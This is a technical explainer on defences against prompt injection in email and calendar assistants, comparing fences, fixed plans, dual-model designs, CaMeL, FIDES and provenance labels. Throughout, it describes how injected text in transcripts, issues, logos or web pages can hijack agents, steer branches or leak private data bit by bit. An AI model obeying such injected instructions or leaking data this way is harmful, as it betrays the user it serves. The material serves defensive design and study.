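A compromise is to let the model propose a memory and have ordinary code show Alice the exact wording before saving it. OpenAI's guide similarly recommends that companies isolate and review what persists between tasks. Alice can review a few entries a week, but an assistant that checks the mail every half hour would propose far more than anyone would read.

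### The reply that can't be sent

Alice asked the assistant to summarize the call, create tasks, send the supplier a follow-up and schedule a meeting. Under a strict fence, the monitor withdraws the tools for sending mail and invitations and for using the shared task list and memory as soon as the first tool call opens the transcript. The assistant can still search her inbox, show her a summary and draft the follow-up on her screen, but it can't send the draft.

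Dongol's definition doesn't reveal this loss, because the reference agent works under the same monitor and can't send the reply either. A monitor that refused every call would be secure by this definition. Developers therefore have to test separately whether the assistant still finishes its work.

The attack through GitHub's MCP server shows the same conflict. A user asked an agent to look at open issues in a public project, and an instruction in one issue made the agent publish private data in a proposed code change. Dongol proves that a fence around the tool for proposing changes would have stopped this. But dealing with an issue often means proposing a change, and the fence would have blocked those changes too.

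Some tasks can be arranged so that withdrawing tools doesn't block them. Before opening the transcript, the assistant can send whatever doesn't depend on it. Alice can also read the summary, start a new session and dictate two sentences for the supplier. The words are then her own, and the assistant has every tool again. This is a small nuisance for a buyer with one call a day, but someone who answers eighty emails a day would be doing most of the assistant's job.

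The fence blocks the follow-up because the monitor checks only which tool the assistant is trying to use and whether it has read untrusted text. But Alice had asked for a message to this supplier before the assistant read the transcript. If the software had recorded her request then, it could allow this message and still block messages to anyone else.

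## Fixing the plan before the message is read

*Plan-then-execute* is a way to record that request. A planner, a language model that has seen only Alice's request, lists the tools to run and their order. The software then works through the list. The list is complete before the software opens the transcript, so nothing the supplier said can add a step.

Suppose Alice asks her assistant to summarise the supplier call and send the summary to her team. The planner might write this:

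```
transcript = read_transcript("supplier call", today)
summary = model("Summarise this call.", transcript)
send_mail(to="Alice's team", subject="Supplier call", body=summary)
```

Here the assistant can still send mail after reading, but only this one message to these recipients. A fence would have withdrawn the mail tool at the first line. As with text-only output, any tool call the summarising model writes is just part of the summary text the team receives.

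The supplier can still change the body of the email. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues give the example of an assistant that sends the day's schedule to its user's boss. An instruction in a calendar entry can't redirect that email or add a second one, but it can replace the schedule with any text. Similarly, Alice's team might read in a message from Alice that she has accepted the new price and that somebody should approve the invoice. They would probably believe this more readily than if the supplier had written to them.

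The competing quotation is safe under this plan because the summarising model received only the transcript and the email goes to colleagues. Neither protection would apply to a follow-up to the supplier that drew on Alice's inbox.

In the notation used earlier, *r* is Alice's request and *x* is the untrusted text. If the plan runs the tools *t*₁, …, *t*ₙ with arguments *a*₁, …, *a*ₙ, then the tools depend only on the request, so (*t*₁, …, *t*ₙ) = *p*(*r*), while each *a*ᵢ may depend on both *r* and *x*. A designer can make some arguments depend only on *r* too. The recipients in Alice's plan do, provided the software looks up "Alice's team" in a list that she maintains. If it used the meeting's guest list instead, the supplier would also receive the summary.

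A plan also protects less when its steps are broad. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues' file-organising assistant, for example, could commit in advance to a command for finding files and a command for moving them. An injection could still make it find confidential files and move them to a public network drive.

### Two models and a controller

Alice's plan needs a model to read the transcript, and that model shouldn't be the one that chooses which tools to call. Willison (2023) proposed separating the two roles in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*. A *privileged model* can use tools but never sees untrusted text, which is read by a *quarantined model* that has no tools. A controller, which is ordinary software, carries out the tool calls and stores the results under names such as `$VAR1`. The privileged model can refer to these names but can't read the text they stand for.

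Alice's request would go through the system like this:

1. The controller gives the request to the privileged model.
2. The privileged model asks for the transcript, to be stored as `$VAR1`.
3. The controller fetches and stores it, and reports only that it has finished.
4. The privileged model asks for a summary of `$VAR1`.
5. The controller runs the quarantined model on the transcript and stores the answer as `$VAR2`.
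6. The privileged model asks the controller to email `$VAR2` to Alice's team.
7. The controller puts the summary into the message and sends it.

The privileged model chooses one step at a time instead of writing the whole plan first. The supplier cannot influence these choices, because the model receives only confirmation that each step has finished.

Willison allows one exception. If the quarantined model has to choose from a fixed set of categories, such as "invoice" or "meeting request", the controller can check that the answer is exactly one of them and pass it on. Any other output is still referred to only by its name, even after other models have reworked it, because an instruction can remain in the text through several rewrites.

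He called his own proposal "pretty bad". It makes an assistant harder to build and less pleasant to use, and a single mistake that lets untrusted text reach the privileged model removes the protection. An error message that quotes the email that caused it might be enough. According to *Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation*, the main limitation is that the privileged model can't reason about the content. It can't detect, for instance, that the summary is about the wrong call.

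The separation also doesn't keep private data out of messages the plan sends. In an example by Dongol, the plan reads Alice's private notes and an attacker's email, asks the quarantined model to write a reply using both, and sends the reply to the attacker. An injection can't add a tool call, but it can make the quarantined model copy the notes into the reply.

### Reading messages one at a time

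In the invoice search described earlier, a separate run of the model looked at each file. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues call this approach the *map-reduce pattern*, after a method for spreading a calculation over many computers. The "map" step processes each item alone, and the "reduce" step combines the results.

Say Alice wants to know how many of her 80 unread emails ask for the volume forecast. The quarantined model reads each email in a fresh context and answers yes or no, and code counts the answers. Someone who sent *k* of the emails can change the count by at most *k*. If one run read all 80 together, a single email could set the count to anything. If a model with tools has to combine the results, code must first check the form of each one, as an executor script would. The drawbacks are that the model has to run 80 times instead of once and that, as with separate summaries for each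 sender, no run can compare two messages.

### Dropping text after use

The patterns so far depend on the user's request being trustworthy, which it may not be if Alice pastes in a paragraph from the supplier. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues address this with *context minimisation*, which removes text from the model's context once it is no longer needed. In their example, a customer asks a car dealer's chatbot for a quote and adds wording meant to get a large discount. The model turns the request into a database query. The software then deletes the request from the context, so its wording can't affect how the model presents the result.

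The wording can still affect the query. Willison, commenting on the paper by Beurer-Kellner and colleagues, said he was slightly confused by this pattern. He thinks it works if the data that comes back can't contain any of the original text.

Agents that choose their steps as they go may also benefit from dropping text from their context. In *AgentSys*, Wen, Xiao and colleagues (2026) measured how much the timing of an injection affects its success, using AgentDojo, a widely used test with 97 simulated tasks in office work, banking, chat and travel. In tasks that took four tool calls, the attack succeeded 60.5% of the time if the injection was in the first result, 15.4% in the second, 5.9% in the third and never in the fourth. They conclude that the model has another chance to follow an instruction each time it rereads its context. That is probably part of the explanation, but by the last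 result the agent also has almost nothing left to do.

### The email and calendar case study

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues apply their patterns to an assistant much like Alice's. A user might ask it to report the status of a project, tell regular collaborators about a holiday, or answer an email with whatever information the sender wants.

They first consider asking the user to confirm every consequential action. This is a small inconvenience on a desktop computer but a much bigger one over a voice interface, and even a careful user may miss hidden data.

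They expect most requests to work as before with plan-then-execute, because they think it "very unlikely" that the choice and order of this type of assistant's actions should depend on untrusted text. The plan does need some flexibility. To announce the holiday, the assistant has to send an unknown number of emails to people it can identify only by searching the mailbox. The attacker can't change the steps but may influence who receives the emails and what they say. They think adding a quarantined model would reduce the assistant's usefulness about as little, but it leaves a similar weakness, because an injection can still tamper with a draft, for example by adding private data or a new injection aimed at the user's colleagues.

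Two of their three example requests show how large this gap is. One involves finding the user's regular collaborators, which they suggest judging by how often the user has recently met or corresponded with someone. If the code counts incoming mail, a stranger could get onto the list by writing often enough. The other is to answer an email. The plan is always to read the email, search the mailbox and reply, but the sender decides what the assistant searches for. The supplier could simply ask what the competitor had offered, and wouldn't need to hide an instruction.

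Beurer-Kellner and colleagues believe, but don't prove, that general-purpose agents are unlikely to offer meaningful and reliable guarantees as long as the agents and their defences both rely on current language models, so all their patterns restrict what an agent can do.

### Control of steps and control of values

*CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two protections. *Control-flow integrity* means the planner alone determines which calls run, in what order and under what conditions. *Data-flow security* means untrusted text can't manipulate the arguments of those calls or the values that determine which conditions are met. Separating the two models guarantees control-flow integrity but not data-flow security.

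An attack on the values a plan uses may not need an injection. Girrens and Wang (2026), in *SPA*, describe a user who has an agent fetch an invoice on Monday and tells it on Tuesday to pay "the invoice we discussed yesterday". The correct plan is to look up the invoice and pay it, but if the invoice contains an attacker's account number, an agent that follows this plan pays the attacker.

Fixing values in advance is harder than fixing steps, because useful values often come from outsiders. *Architecting Secure AI Agents* (Xiang, Zagieboylo and colleagues, 2026) discusses a rule that allows a payment only if the recipient comes from the user's own request. The rule blocks an honest request to pay an emailed bill when the account is named only in the bill. It also doesn't restrict the amount. If the user asks to repay Joe for some flowers and the agent looks up their price online, a false price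 on a web page can make the user overpay. A better rule would have to take into account where each value came from, which the next section covers.

### Requests whose steps depend on the message

Now suppose Alice tells her assistant to do what the supplier asked for in the meeting. This time the assistant should create a task and a calendar entry, but after next week's call the same instruction might require it to send a drawing or do nothing. The planner can't determine which actions are needed, because its only input is Alice's sentence. The safest plan it could write is to extract the supplier's requests and show them to her.

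How often this happens depends on the tasks. *Execute-Only Agents* (Tiwari and Williams, 2026) sorted the 97 AgentDojo tasks by hand and judged that a script could complete 76 of them without a model reading any untrusted text. The other 21 needed a model to read the text, for instance to summarise it or follow instructions in it. The count of 76 is optimistic, because in 56 of those tasks the script would have to guess the format of the data, and the authors haven't yet tested their design. But a task can require reading without requiring new steps, as Alice's summary does. According to *AgentDyn* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026), only six of the 97 tasks require an agent to change its plan along the way.

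Li and colleagues argue that this makes fixed plans look better than they are. They wrote 60 tasks in shopping, software projects and daily life that all require the agent to adapt. Each task includes at least one useful instruction from a third party. For example, a checkout page might tell the agent to log in first. The table gives results for GPT-4o with no defence and with each of four defences. Tool Filter chooses tools based on the request, and CaMeL, from Google DeepMind, turns the request into a fixed program. Progent and DRIFT can change what they allow during the task.

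| Defence | Tasks completed without an attack | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 53.3% | 37.8% |
| Tool Filter | 8.3% | 4.2% |
| CaMeL | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Progent | 6.7% | 1.7% |
| DRIFT | 30.0% | 0.8% |

CaMeL's score of zero is expected because the researchers chose only tasks that a fixed plan can't handle, so we can't use it to estimate how many of Alice's requests would fail. The attack was a standard template, which the researchers concede is weak against the newest models. Li also led the earlier work on DRIFT, the defence that kept the most tasks working. Still, an assistant that can't log in when a page asks it to would frustrate most users.

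Fixed plans can also fail without an attack, even when the steps seemed obvious. Xiang and colleagues imagine an agent that has to fetch last week's sales from a billing service whose address has changed. With a fixed plan, the agent repeats the failed call, whereas an agent that could adapt would look up the new address.

### Planning again after reading

The planner could revise the plan after seeing what the assistant has found, but the steps would then be *p*(*r*, *x*) again, as in an ordinary agent. If the planner reads the transcript, the supplier's remark about the competing quotation can become a step in the new plan. Giving the planner the quarantined model's summary instead doesn't help, because the supplier can influence the summary too.

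The planner could instead receive a value from a short list. If the quarantined model can report only one of five kinds of request, and the planner has prepared a plan for each, the supplier can only choose among those five plans, which gives it about 2.3 bits of control. This works like the executor script and has the same weakness if one of the plans is harmful.

Girrens and Wang rule out replanning entirely. Their system, SPA, calls the planner once for each request and returns neither results nor error reports to it. An attacker therefore can't use a series of rejections to steer the planner towards a plan that passes the checks. To let one request build on another, SPA stores earlier results and shows the planner a description of each, but not its contents, so the planner can refer to Monday's invoice without reading it. In a version of AgentDojo with several requests in a row, SPA retrieved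 the stored result in 95.4% of the cases where a later request could use one. When SPA also checked the values, no attack on the original AgentDojo tasks succeeded, but the share of tasks completed fell from 53.0% to 29.0%.

### Plans as a standard of comparison

Other designs from 2026 let the agent choose its steps as it goes, but check them against a plan. *PlanGuard* (Gong and Deng, 2026) has an isolated planner list the valid actions from the user's instructions alone, then compares the agent's actions with this list. On a test called InjecAgent, this lowered the attack success rate from 72.8% to zero, with false alarms in 1.49% of cases. But InjecAgent's tasks take a single step, as Li and colleagues note, so a planner can easily predict them.

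*ActGuard* (2026) plans only one step ahead. With each action, the agent also names the tools it might need next, before it sees the action's result. If it then chooses a tool it didn't name, a check before the next action considers the mismatch but doesn't automatically forbid the tool, so the agent can adapt. However, the agent predicts from everything it has read so far, so an instruction it read two steps earlier could influence both the prediction and the action.

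In AgentSys, the main agent also plans as it goes but doesn't read tool results directly. It starts a separate worker for each tool call, and the worker returns only values in a format set beforehand. With this isolation alone, 2.19% of attacks on AgentDojo succeeded. Adding a model that checks further tool calls and a filter that removes suspicious text lowered this to 0.78%. The agent completed 64.4% of the tasks, against 63.5% without any defence. These results are much better than a fixed plan achieves on changing tasks, but AgentSys loses the fixed plan's guarantee because, if the format includes a text field, an instruction in that field can reach the main agent, which can call tools.

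Xiang and colleagues accept this tradeoff. They propose that a model review each change of plan, but see only a structured description of the change, never the raw email or web page. They concede that this rules out a complete guarantee, and aim instead to make attacks harder to carry out. Their paper is a position paper, and they haven't tested the proposal.

### Plans with branches

A planner can also keep its plan fixed and prepare for several possibilities. For Alice, it might write a plan in which the assistant creates a task if the supplier asked for a forecast, adds a calendar entry if the supplier proposed a date, and sends a document if the supplier wanted one.

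Foerster and colleagues tried fixing the plan in advance for agents that operate a computer by looking at the screen and clicking. These agents face far more possibilities than a mail assistant, and their plans averaged 39.7 branches, compared with 3.7 for AgentDojo tasks. The researchers report keeping up to 57% of a leading model's performance, but this counts a task as completed if any of five attempts succeeded. On the first attempt, the figure was 28%.

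They also found a new attack they call *branch steering*. The attacker leaves the plan unchanged but makes the quarantined model report something false, so the software takes a harmful branch that the planner wrote for another situation. In one test, an advertisement imitated a cookie notice. The plan included a step for dismissing such notices, so the agent clicked the advertisement and landed on the attacker's site. In Alice's case, the supplier could steer the assistant into the branch that sends a document.

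Zingrillo, Foerster and colleagues built 101 tasks to measure this in *Securing Computer-Use Agents Against Branch Steering Attacks* (2026). The attacks succeeded 89.5% of the time against an agent with separate planning and reading models, only slightly less than the 94.4% against an ordinary one. Before the agent reads anything, the planner in their system, COBRA, attaches limits to each branch, such as which sites it may contact and which values it may send. Ordinary code then checks every web request and tool call against those limits. For Alice's document branch, the limits could allow only the supplier's address and a folder of files meant for suppliers.

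In its developers' own test, COBRA stopped every attack and kept 97% of the usefulness of the unprotected two-model design. The developers counted an attack as successful only if it broke the limits in force, so this result mainly shows that the code enforces those limits. Four tests by other researchers included 1,312 attacks, and COBRA blocked all 1,259 that were of the kinds it covers. Planning without seeing the screen still reduces the number of tasks COBRA can complete. With the model Sonnet 5 in both roles, it completed 38.8% of 361 computer tasks, while an ordinary agent with the same model completed 51.0%.

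COBRA's checks don't cover mail that a program sends through SMTP, the standard protocol for email, though a designer could put similar checks in front of a mail tool. Free text is harder to check. Two of the attacks outside COBRA's scope depended on the meaning of text that the agent was allowed to post. A follow-up to Alice's supplier could likewise come from the right branch, go to the right address and still contain the competing quotation. To stop it, the software would have to detect that the quotation came from a different supplier's email.

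## Tracking where each value came from

A fixed plan determines which tools run, but an outsider may still supply the values that go into them. Suppose Alice tells her assistant to send Bob, a customer, the document he asked for in their last meeting. Bob's address and the document's name are in the meeting notes, a shared file that everyone at the meeting can edit. The plan is to read the notes, find the address and the name, fetch the document and send it. Someone who edits the notes can't add a step, but they can replace Bob's address with another one, or replace the document's name with the name of the salary list. The assistant will then leak a file while following Alice's plan exactly.

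An *origin label* is a mark that software attaches to a value to record where the value came from and who may receive it. Just before each tool call, ordinary code checks the arguments' labels against a *policy*, a rule about which values may go into that tool.

### CaMeL

CaMeL (Debenedetti et al., Google DeepMind, 2025) takes the design with a planning model and a quarantined model and adds labels that record where each value came from. In *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, Willison (2025) wrote that he had seen "alarmingly little progress" on prompt injection in two and a half years, and that CaMeL was finally an exception.

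The planning model turns Alice's request into a program, written in what TechSpot describes as a stripped-down version of Python. For Bob's document, it might write this:

```
notes = read_file("notes of the last meeting with Bob")
address = quarantined_model("Find Bob's email address.", notes)
name = quarantined_model("Which document did Bob ask for?", notes)
document = read_file(name)
send_mail(to=address, subject="Your document", attachment=document)
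```

An interpreter runs the program line by line and makes the tool calls. According to *CaMeLoT* (2026), which describes a later system built on CaMeL, the interpreter labels each value with its *sources* and its permitted *readers*. Before a tool call, the interpreter passes the call, its arguments and their labels to a policy, a Python function that returns "allow" or "deny".

Suppose the policy for `send_mail` requires every recipient to be allowed to read everything in the message. Bob asked for a forecast, which the company's file system lets only Alice and Bob open. If nobody has altered the notes, `address` contains Bob's address, and the interpreter sends the message because Bob may read the forecast. If someone has put an outsider's address in the notes, the program runs the same way up to the last line. The interpreter then blocks the message or asks Alice to confirm it, because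 the outsider may not read the forecast.

| What the notes lead the program to send | Who may read the document | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The forecast, to Bob | Alice and Bob | Sent |
| The forecast, to an outsider | Alice and Bob | Blocked |
| The salary list, to Bob | Alice and the personnel department | Blocked |
| An old price list, to Bob | Alice and Bob | Sent, though it is the wrong document |

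The software cannot detect that the outsider's address is false, because both addresses came from the notes and have the same source label. Only the restriction on readers stops the leak, which is why the old price list is still sent. A stricter policy could require the recipient's address to come from a source that only Alice controls, but it would also block Bob's real address when that comes from the notes. It is better for the program to look up "Bob" in Alice's contacts, since his name was in her request.

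The same policy stops the leak that a fixed plan allows in the follow-up to Alice's supplier. The competing quotation came in an email between Alice and the other supplier, so only those two may read it. If the quarantined model uses the quotation to write the follow-up, the text inherits that restriction, and the policy blocks sending it to the first supplier.

With OpenAI's model o3, CaMeL completed 77% of AgentDojo's tasks, compared with 84% for an undefended agent, according to the summary by Narisetty and colleagues. No injection within CaMeL's threat model succeeded. CaMeL used 2.82 times as many input tokens and 2.73 times as many output tokens, the pieces of text that providers usually charge for. These results come from a fixed set of attacks, and a later section covers attackers who adapt. The 77% applies only to tasks like AgentDojo's, since CaMeL completed none of the tasks that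 Li and colleagues designed to require changes of plan.

The planning model must also write code to handle results it has never seen, whereas an ordinary agent can look at a result and work out its format. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) reports that CaMeL needed a full description of what each tool returns before it could complete a reasonable share of tasks. The paper describes writing these descriptions as a modest job that developers do once for each set of tools. That seems fair for a mailbox, where every message has the same fields, but less so for attachments from strangers.

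*Can CaMeLs Talk?* extends CaMeL to several agents and restricts what they can pass to one another. This matters for the company's second agent, which reads Alice's meeting notes at five o'clock. The notetaker's labels can protect that agent only if it receives them with the summary.

### Biba's rule

CaMeL and similar systems follow a rule from the 1970s called *Biba's integrity model*. As Narisetty and colleagues explain it, a program that reads data less trustworthy than itself drops to that data's trust level, and no program may write to anything above its own level. An assistant's model that has read untrusted text therefore may not authorise an action that requires trust. Both parts of the rule are necessary, because lowering a program's level would have no effect if the program could still send mail in Alice's name.

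A fence applies Biba's rule to a whole session. Once the model reads an untrusted email, its integrity level stays lower for the rest of the session, even for steps unrelated to that email. CaMeL avoids this by never showing untrusted text to the planning model. The quarantined model reads the text and drops to the text's level, but this doesn't reduce what it can do because it had no authority to begin with.

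The policy in Bob's case is looser than Biba's rule because it lets an address from a shared file determine where a message goes. Biba's rule would require someone with enough authority to first *endorse* the address, which means raising it to a trusted level. Most useful assistants need exceptions like this, and their policies have to define them.

### FIDES

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes FIDES, a Microsoft system that keeps two labels for each value. The *integrity* label is either trusted or untrusted. The *confidentiality* label is the set of people who may read the value.

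When the software combines two values, the result is trusted only if both were trusted, and only people who could read both may read it. If *R*(*x*) is the set of permitted readers of *x*, then the readers of a text made from *x* and *y* are *R*(*x*) ∩ *R*(*y*), the people in both sets. Alice and her supplier may read the transcript of their call, and Alice and the competitor may read the competing quotation, so a text based on both has

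{Alice, supplier} ∩ {Alice, competitor} = {Alice}.

The software assumes that a language model's output depends on everything the model read, because it can't look inside the model to find out which input a sentence came from. This assumption is safe but often too strict.

FIDES can enforce two main policies. The first allows a consequential action only if the decision to take it and all its arguments are trusted. The second allows a message to be sent only if every recipient is permitted to read its contents. With the first policy alone, the assistant could send confidential data to anyone, but only when trusted text led it to, and Costa and colleagues assume the user intended that. With the second alone, an injection could still make the assistant send pointless or false messages, but could not make it leak confidential data.

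The FIDES planner, unlike CaMeL's, chooses its steps one at a time and can see some of the results. If it saw an email, its whole context would become untrusted. When a result has a more restrictive label than the context, the software therefore stores it in a *variable* and shows the planner only the variable's name, as in Willison's two-model design. It does this for each field separately, so the planner might see when an email arrived but not its subject or body. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) notes that keeping untrusted data out of the planner's context this way allows more flexible control of information.

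A policy can then apply different rules to different arguments of the same tool call. For example, it can require a trusted recipient for a message to Alice's team but accept a body that depends on untrusted text. The emailed summary of the supplier's call would pass this check even with false statements in it.

Sometimes the planner needs information from the hidden text. Costa and colleagues give the example of an assistant that must check three emails for a meeting request and create a calendar entry if it finds one. The planner queries a quarantined model for a true-or-false answer and reads only that answer. If it is true, the planner requests the details, which stay hidden in a variable, and passes them to the calendar tool. FIDES records the type of each value in its label, so a policy can accept an untrusted true-or-false value, which carries at most one bit, and reject untrusted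 free text. But the date and guest list still come from the email. A cautious policy would also require the guests to be people Alice knows, because the calendar tool may send them invitations.

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo with GPT-4o. The table compares FIDES with an ordinary agent, each with and without policy checks. They measured how often the agents completed tasks when there were no attacks.

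| Agent | Successful injections | Office tasks completed | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, no checks | 152 | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% |
| Ordinary, with checks | 0 | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| FIDES, no checks | 21 | 63.5% | 50.0% | 65.0% | 63.8% |
| FIDES, with checks | 0 | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% |

The policy checks stopped the attacks with either agent. The hidden variables kept more of the tasks working once the checks were on. On office tasks, the closest to Alice's, the checks halved the ordinary agent's score but lowered FIDES's by only 4.5 percentage points. Switching to a better model, OpenAI's o1, raised the share of travel tasks FIDES completed under the checks from 41% to 68%.

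The zeros depend on what counts as a successful attack. AgentDojo's own scoring recorded three successes against FIDES with checks, which the researchers ruled out after inspecting them. In this and the other tests, they didn't count attacks that changed a text without changing the agent's steps or revealing anything confidential. That makes sense for a test of information flow, but it means a false summary doesn't count as a successful attack, even though Alice might act on it. The tested version also left out the restriction to true-or-false answers, because most AgentDojo tasks didn't need it, so the results don't show how well that part works.

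Some of the failures were intended, because many banking tasks ask the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it, which the policy exists to prevent. Others were the model's mistakes, such as mixing up variable names. One success looks more like an accident. The user had asked the agent to change a password if it found a suspicious transaction. The agent could see the amounts but not the descriptions, which were in variables. It decided that a large payment was suspicious and changed the password without reading further. The policy allowed the change because every value the agent relied on was labeled as trusted, which rules out influence from an attacker's text but doesn't make the decision sensible.

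FIDES can also be expensive. Foerster and colleagues ran FIDES and CaMeL on 17 tasks that required operating programs on a screen, with up to five attempts each. CaMeL cost $5.40 and FIDES cost $76.07, mainly because FIDES used 51.7 million input tokens and CaMeL used 3.0 million. These tasks take many more steps than sending an email, so the gap would probably be smaller for Alice. Costa and colleagues say they haven't optimised FIDES for efficiency.

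### Who assigns the first label

The interpreter can combine labels correctly only if the initial labels are right, but Narisetty and colleagues consider the assignment of those labels under-specified in such systems. They also warn that the deployed form of FIDES treats a value as trusted if a developer forgets to label it. Treating unlabeled values as untrusted would be safer, because a forgotten label would then cause a blocked message, which somebody would notice.

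Costa and colleagues avoided this problem in the AgentDojo test by labelling a field as untrusted if any of the benchmark's attacks used it. Alice's company doesn't have a list of future attacks, so it has to assign labels based on what it knows about each message.

Costa and colleagues treat an email's sender and recipients as its readers. This is a good first guess, but they point out that people may have shared the email more widely. In that case, the policy blocks some harmless messages. A more serious mistake is possible with files. If an old sharing link lets the whole company read a file that Alice considers private, the label is based on those permissions rather than her wishes.

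To decide whether an email is trusted, the software has to know who sent it, but anyone can type a colleague's address into the "From" field. Costa and colleagues suggest relying on DMARC, a standard that lets a receiving mail server check whether a message really came from the domain it claims. DMARC detects a forged address at a domain that uses it properly, but not a similar-looking domain or a criminal who has logged in to the colleague's account. The software should therefore compare the full authenticated address with a list, and treat even an exact match only as evidence of which account sent the message, not of who was using it.

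Authentication also covers the message as a whole, so a colleague's reply passes every check even if it quotes the supplier at the bottom. Labelling the whole body as untrusted is safe, but then almost every internal message about a supplier becomes untrusted. The software could instead compare the quoted part with the original in Alice's mailbox. If the words match, the quoted part gets the original's label, and if they don't, it counts as untrusted. The new text at the top gets the colleague's label. This would handle ordinary replies fairly well, but if the colleague pasted a paragraph from the supplier into the new text, that paragraph would wrongly get the colleague's label.

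Transcripts are harder to trace. Everyone on the call is a reader of what was said, apart from those who arrived late or left early, but the author of each statement can be difficult to identify. A notetaker on Alice's computer can distinguish her words from everybody else's without recognising voices, by recording her microphone separately from the sound of the call. If she uses loudspeakers, though, her microphone also picks up the supplier's voice. In a meeting room with one microphone, the notetaker has to guess who is speaking, and a wrong guess can make the assistant treat the supplier's request as Alice's instruction. The names shown in a video call are not reliable either, since participants can often choose their own.

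Even perfect speaker labels would solve only part of the problem. If Alice says, "I'll send the volume forecast on Friday", her words are enough to create a task. But people on calls more often say, "Yes, I'll do that." A model then has to read the supplier's previous sentence to find out what "that" means, which makes its answer untrusted. The safest default is to treat the whole transcript as untrusted, except for complete statements from Alice's own microphone.

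Costa and colleagues mention that a system could relabel an untrusted document as trusted after a classifier finds no injection in it. This would make the assistant more useful, but the guarantee would then depend on the classifier recognising every attack, and labels were supposed to remove that dependence.

### Keeping the label attached

A label can also disappear while the assistant is working. *Agentic AI Defense* (Yocam, Vaidyan and colleagues, 2026) studies this with an instruction hidden in the company logo of an email signature. The attacker stores the instruction in the picture's data, for example by changing the pixels too slightly for anyone to see, so a filter that looks for suspicious text finds none. The instruction appears only when a tool extracts it from the picture. If the system labels only the text of incoming messages, the extracted words have no label. One agent then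 passes them to another, which treats them as an ordinary result of the first agent's work.

Yocam and colleagues call their remedy *decode-time provenance binding*. Trusted software handles all tool calls and labels a tool's output as untrusted as soon as the tool decodes hidden or encoded content. Any value made even partly from an untrusted value also becomes untrusted. The software signs each label with a secret key so that an agent can't alter or invent labels. It also keeps its own record of where every value came from and which untrusted content has entered each agent's context. Without this record, a hijacked agent could present a valid label that belonged to a different, harmless value.

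In a test of 24 hidden instructions, all 24 worked against a system with no defence. A keyword scanner and a filter for suspicious patterns each let through 62.5%, while provenance binding let through none. A simpler labelling system did as well as provenance binding inside a single trusted program, but failed when the label had to pass through an agent the attacker controlled.

The defence also blocked a third of the legitimate tasks. All of the tasks worked after the researchers added a way for an authorised party to promote a value to trusted, with a record of each promotion. The number of attacks is small, and the attack works only if the assistant runs a tool that finds the hidden text. Most summarisers don't need to run such a tool on a logo. The finding about relays applies more widely, because Alice's notetaker, task list and mail program come from different companies. A signed label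 protects her only if the last program in the chain checks it.

### Writing the policies

Somebody also has to decide which labels each tool will accept. *CapLite* (2026), which compares several defences on small models, ran CaMeL with the separate policies its developers had written for each group of AgentDojo tasks. Alice's company would need policies for its own tools, and would have to revise them whenever a tool changed. A general rule about permitted readers covers most outgoing mail, but it can't determine whether a supplier may propose a meeting or a colleague may create a task for Alice.

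A correct policy can still cause a task to fail if the planner has no access to it. In one AgentDojo task, the user wants a password reset link from the mailbox. FIDES failed because its planner couldn't distinguish trusted senders from untrusted ones. Costa and colleagues suggest giving planners access to the labels and policies, so that planners could search only for links from trusted addresses and avoid steps that the software will block.

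Sequeira and Iqbal (2026), in *Agent-Sentry*, try to avoid hand-written policies by learning from an agent's earlier legitimate runs. Their system records the order of the tool calls and the origin of each argument. For example, an email agent may often read a message and forward it, but forwarding a message and then deleting it would be unusual and might be an attacker removing the evidence. A classifier allows calls that resemble earlier ones and blocks those that look malicious. For the rest, ordinary code checks whether sensitive values are already known and come from trusted sources. If that check is inconclusive, another language model compares the call with the user's request.

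Agent-Sentry blocked 94.3% of the injections that would otherwise have succeeded on AgentDojo and AgentDyn, and allowed about 95% of legitimate runs. This is a good result for a system that needs no policies, but it's a different kind of protection from CaMeL's. The agent reports where each argument came from, and an agent that follows an attacker's instruction may report this wrongly. Sequeira and Iqbal acknowledge that these reports aren't fully trustworthy on their own. An attack that resembles normal work may also pass the classifier. For example, if a supplier receives a follow-up after every call, a message that an attacker causes the assistant to send to that supplier may look routine.

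### Leaks through branches, errors and delays

Dongol examines what the labels guarantee when they are all correct and the policies are sensible. Dongol adds them to the agent described earlier, in which an injection can make the quarantined model copy Alice's private notes into a reply to the attacker.

In the labelled version, Tagged Dual LLM, the software marks the notes as private, and any answer based on them becomes private too. The monitor blocks any attempt to send private values to the attacker. Dongol proves that this agent is relatively secure whatever the quarantined model does, so the proof covers every injection.

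Another agent, Tagged Branch, has the same labels and the same monitor, but isn't secure. Its plan queries the quarantined model and sends the attacker a 1 or a 0 depending on the answer. A programmer wrote both numbers into the plan, so neither is private, and both pass the monitor's check. But the attacker can use an email to tell the model to answer according to what the notes contain. The attacker then learns one bit of information about the notes, even though the message contains nothing copied from them.

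Alice's assistant could leak her price limit through its choice between two replies. Suppose its plan answers each email from the supplier with either "Thank you, we have what we need" or "Thank you, we will reply this week", and the model that chooses between them can also see her inbox. The supplier asks the model to choose the first reply if Alice's price limit is above €500. Each reply reveals one bit, so ten emails with different price thresholds are enough to find the limit among 1,024 possible prices.

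To prevent this, the software could also label whatever a program does after a private condition. Dongol says that CaMeL has a strict mode for this, but doesn't test that mode. FIDES doesn't try to close this channel. Costa and colleagues show that its tracking stops private data from flowing directly into a message, but an attacker who can see the sequence of tool calls may still learn something from the agent's choices. They consider a complete ban too restrictive, because it would essentially stop the assistant from using any tool with publicly visible effects after it had read anything secret. A less restrictive precaution for Alice's two sentences is to give the model that chooses between them only the supplier's email, so that its choice can't depend on her inbox.

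Refusals can also leak information. Tagged Dual LLM stops being secure if the attacker can see the refused message, for instance because an automatic error report quotes it. Dongol finds that revealing only which tool the monitor refused is harmless for this agent, but for another agent the refusal depends on one of Alice's private settings and so reveals it. The safest error report goes to Alice alone. The supplier may also learn something from the absence of a message, and Dongol notes that the main definitions don't cover leaks through the number of messages in general.

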